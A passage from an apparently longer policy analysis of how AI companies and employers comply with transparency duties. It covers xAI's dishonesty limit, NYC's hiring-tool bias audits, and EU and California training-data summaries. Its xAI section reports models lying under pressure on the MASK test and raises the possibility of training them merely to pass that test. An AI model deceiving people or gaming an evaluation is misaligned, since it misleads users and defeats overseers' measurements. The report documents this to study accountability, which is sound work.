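Low scores are more informative where secrecy would defeat a commitment's purpose. Companies averaged 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws in AI systems, and half of them scored zero. A company that runs such a programme has good reason to advertise it, because a reward can't attract reports if nobody knows about it. Scores on the public reporting commitment are also informative, because a company that doesn't publish the promised information about a covered model has broken the commitment. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to market the models, but only five reported safety evaluations.

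The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues took published statements at face value and gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. The average of 92% for watermarking is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. They did reject some companies' claims. For instance, they rejected Salesforce's bug bounty programme as proof that it kept its promise on outside reporting, because Salesforce did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

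### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models by "meaningful margins", but published no safety report with it. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House reports on all major releases that advanced the state of the art, and that this model almost certainly qualified. According to TIME, Google published the first model card, a document describing the model and its tests, 22 days after the release, and it included only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages about specific evaluations, in which it had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

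Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card once the model left this trial stage. But days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. OpenAI also used its own definition to avoid a report that spring, when it published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

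In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous checks by outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But Google told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 only after releasing it, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it.

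Whether Google broke a promise depends on how strictly one reads the commitments. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House fact sheet sets a deadline for publishing a report after a release, and in Seoul companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google did eventually publish its report, but this looks like compliance in form only, because a report that comes out weeks after the public gets the model is too late for anyone to question the release. The parliamentarians asked Google to commit to a set timeline and to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Either change would make future delays much harder to defend.

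### xAI and the 50% limit on lying

xAI signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework that applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop. Many of the thresholds were placeholders. The limit on lying, for example, was "X%", with 50% as a possible value. The company planned to publish an update within three months but missed that deadline, as the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed (Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, covered the finding). In July it released a new flagship model, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described.

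xAI published the finished framework on 20 August 2025. It set one numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model. xAI would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on a test called MASK, which asks a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to lie. In one example, the model first answers whether living woolly mammoths can be found at the San Diego Zoo. It then plays a marketing assistant for the zoo answering a tourist's question about the mammoths. The model counts as dishonest if it holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure.

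Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer any request that did not show clear criminal intent. The company concluded that the result posed no serious concern, since the model was meant for coding and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Yet the card also says that xAI ran the test on the coding model because people could use it as a general-purpose chat model.

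The limit had no exception for coding models, as a critic on the AI Lab Watch blog pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI had a possible defence at the end of its framework, where it had written that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. In the February draft, xAI had also written there that safeguards were adequate "only if" the model scored within the thresholds, but it had removed that sentence by August. xAI did not use this defence in the model card, and it did not acknowledge that it had exceeded its own limit.

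The release may not have been especially dangerous. The same critic argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, because it measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, not whether it secretly pursues its own goals. The limit was also lax, since evasive answers do not count as lies and a model could therefore pass while rarely telling the truth. An earlier xAI model, Grok 2, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%. However, Gallagher wrote in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that loss of control is arguably a greater concern with coding agents, which act more independently than a chatbot.

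The case is an unusually clear test of deterrence because detection was certain. xAI chose the limit, ran the test and published the score, but still released the model even though it did not meet the limit.

Later models scored close to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives that model a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off, and Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. xAI may have made its models more honest to meet the limit, or it may have trained them to do well on this particular test. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

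xAI kept the 50% limit in the framework it wrote in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53, which made such frameworks legally binding. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI dropped it, and no other numerical threshold remains. The company now promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". Anyone can see that 71.9% is more than 50%, but outsiders have no comparable way to show that a risk was unacceptable.

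Other companies have also loosened their promises. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a company can often rewrite an inconvenient promise instead of breaking it.

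### Transparency beyond safety

Companies also choose how much to reveal about matters on which they have made no specific promise. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers on this since 2023, using 100 indicators that range from the sources of training data to how people use the finished model. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and scored 13 of them. Six of the 13, including Anthropic and xAI, did not prepare a report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

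The average score on Stanford CRFM's transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition. Part of this drop comes from changes in method. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that the researchers revised the indicators and made several of them stricter. They also scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. These additions cannot explain why Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, though the stricter indicators might explain some of those losses. The clearest evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs, one of the more transparent developers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

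IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. The top three companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses, which can demand information and buy elsewhere if they don't get it. This would fit the idea that reputation plays a role in deterrence, but three companies are too few to establish it.

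A company's rank also depends heavily on the questions asked. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments, where IBM scored only 53%, but IBM ranked above OpenAI in the transparency index. The index gives much more weight to how companies build their models, and companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. For many of the topics on which companies disclose least, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

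## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen job applicants and carries fines. According to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), the law made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It regulates the employers that use the software, not the companies that develop it. But much like the newer AI laws, it requires a company to publish a document and gives the regulator little other information.

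### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The output must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement about whom to hire or promote. A program that only sorts résumés at the start of hiring can qualify, even if a person makes the final choice.

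The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains what the law covers in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers must comply if the job is at an office in the city, even part-time, or is remote but attached to such an office. The law also covers employment agencies in the city, but it does not cover software that searches for promising people who have not yet applied.

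An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, although one of those two normally commissions the audit. The employer must also post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website.

An employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and must tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The employer must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, but does not have to provide one.

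A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though they found the law unclear about whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting.

### The impact ratio

Each audit must report an impact ratio for every sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Asian women. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selected, and divides it by the highest group's rate. In an example from the city's rule, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), the highest rate of any racial group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor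 compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a selection method may be discriminatory and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In the city's second example, a tool that scores "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.58 for white applicants compared with Hispanic applicants. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking the law's rules, although it might violate other anti-discrimination laws.

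Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the first example, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, giving them a ratio of 0.79, the only one below 0.8. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate. In the real audits that Wright and colleagues collected, this exception removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups.

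### How employers decide whether the law applies

The City Council did not define "substantially assist", so the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defined it by rule. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Under the law, one employer may need an audit and another may not, even if they use the same résumé-scoring program and it is equally biased in both cases. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience needs an audit because the score has the most weight. An employer that gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and experience 30% doesn't need one unless it lets the score overrule the other factors.

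Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives a hiring tool, and many employers probably never write it down. California's SB 53 at least bases its scope on the number of computing operations used in training, even if only the developer knows that number. In New York, scope depends on how an employer describes its own decisions. An employer that wants to avoid the law can give a tool slightly less weight, or conclude that its recruiters never gave it much.

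### Looking for the audits of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested how much of the required information a job seeker could find. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and did not submit applications. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything, which turned up two more audits.

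| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample consisted mostly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The law had been in force for only about four months, and compliance may have improved since.

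The compliance rate cannot be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many of the employers had to publish anything. If 20% of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city used covered tools, about 53 needed an audit, and the 14 reports would mean that 26% of them complied. If 60% used covered tools, the rate would be 9%. If only the 14 employers with reports used them, the rate would be 100%.

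Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have correctly decided that its tool is outside the law. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report somewhere hard to find. An outsider may also find no notice because the law lets employers send notices to applicants by post or email.

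Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well be right, but several companies told applicants on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers tools that are given the most weight in a decision. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its software. Another told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, in order to comply, so the law changed at least one company's behaviour in a way that a count of posted audits would not show.

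### Why an employer might hide a finished audit

The published audits looked good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study by the same research group, people in the auditing industry said that many, perhaps most, hiring tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results.

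Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad audit. A rejected applicant or a federal regulator can use a bad ratio on a public website as evidence in a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fines. Suppose that publishing would add $200,000 to an employer's expected legal costs. Even if the employer expected the maximum fine of $547,500 for a year without publishing, hiding the audit would save money on average as long as the chance of punishment was below about 37%. A realistic fine would be smaller, so the city would have to catch nearly every employer that hid an audit to remove the incentive.

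The researchers knew of one employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions, and may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York. The evidence for selective publication is mostly second-hand, but the practice would fit employers' incentives and explain why the posted results are so much better than those auditors have seen. If it is common, the posted audits give job seekers too favourable a picture of hiring software in general.

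### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. DCWP had identified one problem when it reviewed bias audits that 32 companies had posted, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits and identified at least 17 potential problems.

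The auditors attributed the gap to how DCWP did its reviews. The agency had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" but did not use it, and did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when deciding whether a company had broken the law. No tribunal has confirmed the 17 potential violations, and one company may account for several of them. Still, DCWP was reviewing public documents with a list of required contents. If it missed most of the problems there, it was unlikely to notice an employer that wrongly claimed to be exempt.

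In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described the agency's approach as "education-first" and said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

To test how the city handles complaints, the auditors also called 311, its general hotline, about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75% of their calls, which never reached DCWP. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a consultancy's account of the audit, Timko and Schmidt also mention incomplete documentation and little proactive enforcement. DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff across its divisions, write down its procedures and,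 where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools.

### Why so few applicants complain

DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period that the Comptroller examined, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The faulty hotline explains only part of this. If everyone had complained by phone and three-quarters of the calls had gone astray, two complaints received would imply about eight made, in two years and in a city with millions of workers. (People can also complain online, so the true number was probably lower.)

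A more basic problem is that applicants rarely know they have anything to complain about. A rejected applicant cannot tell whether a recruiter or a program made the decision, or how much weight the program's score had. DCWP asks complainants to give the tool's name and type and to explain the suspected violation. Applicants would normally learn such details from the employer, so an employer that illegally gives no notice also deprives them of the information they need to report it.

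In the formula from deterrence theory, exposure is more likely when more people know about the violation. Ten thousand people may apply to a company, but they do not add to the chance of detection if none of them knows about the tool. The recruiters and the vendor do know about it, but they have little to gain from reporting an employer or a customer.

Even suspicious applicants would struggle to check whether an employer had complied. Wright's students were trained and knew what to look for, yet they often failed to find the documents after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. They also confused the documents with privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits. Only 31% of the records they flagged as possible bias audits were actually bias audits. Complaints from the public would probably include many similar mistakes, each taking up an investigator's time.

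The city could require every employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. An employer that posted neither would clearly be in breach, and DCWP could find it without waiting for a complaint. Some employers would make false statements, so the agency would still need to inspect a sample of companies, but it would know what each one had claimed.

### A more aggressive agency in 2026

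DCWP has changed considerably since the period the Comptroller audited. Its commissioner under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, is Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (April 2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn advised companies to reassess their compliance. By November, the agency had a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), from The Chief, a newspaper for the city's public employees, reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

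This should make employers worry more about detection, and WilmerHale tells its clients to list their automated hiring tools now. But the agency's early priorities also include pricing, subscriptions and other worker protections, which take up the same investigators' time. Levine can issue subpoenas, which could in principle reveal how an employer weighs a tool's score. However, WilmerHale describes that power when discussing the city's consumer protection law, and Wright and colleagues found that Local Law 144 itself gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively.

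A bill introduced on 20 May and still in committee would create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP, with an online portal for complaints about AI that violates consumer protection law (NYC Council, 2026). If the portal also accepted complaints about hiring tools, it could fix the routing problem that the auditors found. It would do little for applicants who do not know that software screened them. DCWP's promise to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools would help them more, because investigators could ask how an employer uses the score without waiting for a complaint.

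## Public summaries of training data in the EU and California

The EU requires every provider of a GPAI model to publish a summary of the data used to train it. Anyone can see which models are on the market, so researchers can list them and count how many lack a summary. A missing summary is clearer evidence of noncompliance than a missing bias audit on a New York employer's website, because the employer may not have needed an audit. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has counted missing summaries since January 2026, both before and after the AI Office gained the power to fine providers.

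### What the EU template requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of a model's training content, based on a template from the AI Office. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and should help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights.

The AI Office published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe it as a six-page form in three parts. In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model and states what kinds of data it used, such as text or images. In the second, it lists its sources: public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from the web, data from users, synthetic data (generated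 by AI models) and anything else. In the third, it explains how it dealt with copyright holders' limits on automated copying and how it removed illegal content.

The template is most specific about web scraping. Providers must name their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and list the top 10% of domains by the volume of content they scraped. But they can report the size of their datasets in broad ranges. The European think tank Open Future criticized the template in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) as far too weak to hold providers to account.

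The EU duty to publish a training data summary follows the timetable of the Act's other general-purpose AI rules, so the AI Office could not fine providers for ignoring it during the first year. Since August 2026, the maximum fine has been 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Summaries for older models are due by August 2027.

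### From five summaries to 80

In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish summaries began, Blankvoort and colleagues searched company websites, model pages and technical reports. They found four documents labelled as summaries, from the AI platform Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They also counted a file about Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the official template but did not use the template's title. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

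Some of these companies had published a few sentences instead. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began and wrote a single sentence about its training data, mentioning public information from the internet and information from partners, users and human trainers. Open Future found similarly short passages for new models from Google and Mistral, although all three companies had signed the Code of Practice.

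Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were working on understanding the requirements, while Mistral did not reply. That answer would have been reasonable in August 2025, when the template was new, but it was less convincing five months later because both companies have large legal departments and much smaller teams had already filled in the form. Open Future suspected that the companies were delaying until fines became possible, each waiting for another to publish first.

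In March, the same researchers reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the leading developers had still published no summaries. Five months later, the lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI had each published at least one. The December figures are from the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

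| Date | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | No count | – |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the share found fell by three percentage points. That difference is too small to mean much, because the shares mix a count of documents with a count of models. Google covers whole families of models with a single document, while Anthropic and Mistral write separate ones for models in the same family. A company with five models could therefore add anywhere from one to five summaries to the count while covering all of them.

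The lab also has to decide which models need their own summary. In August, it found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is only a modified version of Luna, the same summary might cover both. The lab said it planned to treat such models as separate in future, which can lengthen the list of missing summaries even if no company changes its behaviour.

New releases and better searching increase the numbers in both columns. The researchers said they had to "accidentally" stumble on some companies' summaries in August, so a few of the December additions may be older documents they had overlooked. The December total also includes nine files for older models in Microsoft's Phi family, such as Phi-1 from 2023, which do not need a summary until August 2027. Without them, the share is 61%. The missing list includes no models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot,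 although the lab had found no summaries from either in August.

Of the 46 models for which the lab found no summary, 36 come from companies that have published at least one other summary, and 14 are Google's. Anthropic has summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models but none for Opus 4.1, 4.5 or 4.6. It seems to have started with new releases and not gone back to models released during the year without fines, even though the later deadline doesn't cover those models. IBM, the top scorer in the transparency index, has four of the 46 models, and the lab found no summary for any IBM model.

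### Did the threat of fines produce the summaries?

The timing is consistent with deterrence. For at least seven months, the researchers could find no summaries from the leading developers, but several of them had summaries by the week fines became possible. The chance of detection was high all along because anyone could see that the summaries were missing, but the size of the penalty changed in August.

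But other things changed in the same months. Companies had more time to study the template, and the AI Office was talking to them informally. Journalists and researchers publicized the gaps. Once one large company had published a summary, its competitors could see how little detail it had disclosed and do the same. Companies also kept releasing models, each of which needed a summary. No similar group of companies had the same duty without the prospect of a fine, so the effect of that prospect cannot be separated from these other causes using the counts.

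Fines also cannot explain every summary. The four small developers published theirs when no fine was possible, and Microsoft has published summaries for some models ahead of the 2027 deadline. A legal duty without a penalty seems not to have been enough for the largest companies, at least in the first seven months, and the approaching start of enforcement probably helped.

### How the researchers grade a summary

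Blankvoort and colleagues score each summary on 242 metrics, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives contact details. For each metric, the evaluator awards 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unusable, then multiplies the result by a weight that reflects the metric's importance.

Each metric belongs to one of eight sections and measures one of six qualities. Seven of the sections follow the template, and the other covers the document as a whole. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness grade. The researchers average the scores for each quality within a section, combine these averages into transparency and usefulness scores for the section, and then average those scores across sections.

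Because each section counts equally, a metric matters more in a section with fewer metrics. General information has 54 metrics and user data has 14, so, ignoring the weights, a typical user data metric affects the result almost four times as much. This seems sensible, since most readers care more about whether a company trained on their conversations than about its contact details.

A low grade does not prove a violation, because the researchers treat the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that go further. One person scored each of the first five summaries and a second person checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but their agreement would be stronger evidence of reliability if both had scored separately. It is also hard to judge from outside whether a summary is correct, so a company could get a good grade for a false summary if it is clear and complete.

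By early December, the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. The table compares several small or open developers with five of the largest companies.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| SpeakLeash | 1 | B+ | C+ |
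| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |

Differences in how developers obtain data may explain part of this gap. A project that trains on well-known public datasets risks little by naming them. Bria AI also gets high grades, but it says it trains only on licensed data, so it has to disclose relatively little on the form. A company that scrapes much of the web has more to describe and faces more potential lawsuits. Still, Nvidia got a B for transparency on its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, so large companies can do better than a C.

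All six of OpenAI's summaries, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, received the same grades. Fines, or whatever else led the company to publish the summaries, have not yet made them more informative.

### What the large companies leave out

The least useful entries do not answer the question. Microsoft responded to the form's question about whether it had used public data to train Phi-4 by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Phi-4's file scored zero for scraped data and had no section on user data. Microsoft had not labelled the file as its legal summary, so the company may not have meant it as one.

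By August, the main problem was vagueness. The AI Accountability Lab found that most providers said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version. The archive publishes new versions regularly, so website owners cannot check whether their pages were included without knowing the version. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires domains. Some providers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, and publishers need those names to block specific crawlers.

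Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, without saying when the rest was collected. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it does. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources that were the subject of lawsuits at the time.

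The lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty. The documents alone cannot prove that motive, and lawyers might reasonably disagree about how much detail is "sufficient". But an empty field for domains or crawlers is an omission under any reading of the template.

Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four small developers whose summaries they had found in January, and only the Swiss team had replied by the time they wrote. It agreed with the criticisms and said it would take them into account in its next summary.

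### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office can demand the information that these summaries leave out. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in August 2026. The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. The questions about training relate to both the providers' copyright policies and their summaries. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says that the AI Office is investigating whether providers comply with their duty to publish summaries.

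Mätzler describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and sees its new questions as a sign that it expects companies to have prepared. The Office can use a request to find out what outsiders cannot, such as whether a company that left the list of domains blank has one internally, or whether a model without a summary is a variant of a model that has one.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any finding or fine over a training summary by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but these concern safety incidents. Three months is short for an investigation of this size, but companies deciding how much to write in their next summary have not yet seen a competitor punished for writing too little.

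### California's 12 questions and the short answers

California's AB 2013 requires much of the same information but has no official form. Its 12 items include the sources of the data, how the data serves the system's purpose, the number and types of data points, and any material protected by copyright, trademark or patent. Developers must also state whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it contains personal information or aggregate consumer information. The remaining items are how they cleaned or processed the data, when they collected it, when they first used it, and whether they used synthetic data.

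In its disclosure, OpenAI names only broad sources and says it began collecting data around 2018, according to Popular AI. Anthropic's answers are longer, but Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, found several of them incomplete. For the number of data points, Anthropic wrote that it trains on "billions of tokens" (a token is a short piece of text), along with images and other media. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or 15,000 billion, in 2024. Anthropic's answer may be literally true, but it would fit a model trained on that much text or on a thousand times less.

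Anthropic referred readers to each model's technical report to find out when it collected public data. Johnston checked the report on Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's newest public model, and found neither the collection period nor the dates when Anthropic first used the datasets. The company also wrote that its data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present", which would be true of any dataset.

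Johnston also argues that the disclosure leaves out important sources. Anthropic bought and scanned large numbers of printed books, and it faces a $1.5 billion settlement over claims about its training data. In describing its sources, Anthropic mentions neither the scanning project nor the pirated book collections revealed in litigation. It says only that the data "may include" material covered by others' intellectual property rights. If purchased books count as data from third parties, omitting the scanning project could be consistent with a "high-level summary".

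Johnston, a critic, reads AB 2013 fairly strictly. His claim that Anthropic used AI to write its disclosure rests on detection software and matters less than whether the answers are complete. He considers Anthropic's disclosure perhaps the best of the three he examined and calls OpenAI's and xAI's similarly vague. All three seem to comply only formally, and the missing dates may be a failure to do even that.

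xAI published its California disclosure in the last days of December 2025, just before the law took effect. Yet in March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues still found no EU summary from the company. One explanation is that California could sue from the first day, while the EU could not impose fines until August. Another is that a few broad answers are much easier to write than the EU's form. The case at least shows that the same company can treat two similar duties very differently.

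### xAI's challenge in court

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. On 16 January it asked the court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued, in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The motion rests on three parts of the US Constitution.

The Takings Clause forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI argues that details of its training data are trade secrets, which lose their value once competitors can read them. According to the law firm Goodwin, xAI makes this argument in its complaint about the number of tokens, the types of data, how the data serves a model's purpose, and any account of sources more specific than "the Internet writ large".

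On free speech, xAI argues that the law must pass "strict scrutiny", which would require the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. xAI says the law would also fail an easier test, because consumers care about how well a model performs and only competitors would benefit from the details.

xAI's remaining argument is that the law is too vague. It does not define "high-level", so a cautious company might disclose more than it has to. There is some tension between this and the claim about trade secrets. If nobody knows how much detail the law requires, it is hard to show that it requires a company to publish a secret.

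California answers that the summaries are factual statements about a product, and that such statements deserve less protection than other speech. The state told the appeals court that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. It argues that people can use the information to compare systems and understand where the systems' biases might come from. The Knight Institute supports a relaxed standard for laws that provide accurate information about commercial products.

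California also says that xAI has not identified any trade secret that the law would force it to publish, because the law requires only general descriptions. This is a good defence in court, but it could weaken the law in practice by making it easier for companies to defend disclosures that contain almost no information.

When Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request in March, he treated the disclosures, on the early record, as commercial speech and applied a less demanding test called intermediate scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" for xAI, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

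The judge later paused the case while xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeals court heard arguments on 18 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend enforcement for now, so the constitutional questions may take much longer to settle.

The outcome could affect other transparency laws. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, warn that a win on free speech grounds would give companies a way to challenge every state's AI disclosure rules, including SB 53. They filed a brief supporting California, so they have reason to emphasize this risk, but the concern is plausible because SB 53 also compels companies to publish statements. A win on trade secret grounds would probably matter less for SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets.

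### Would fuller summaries help anyone?

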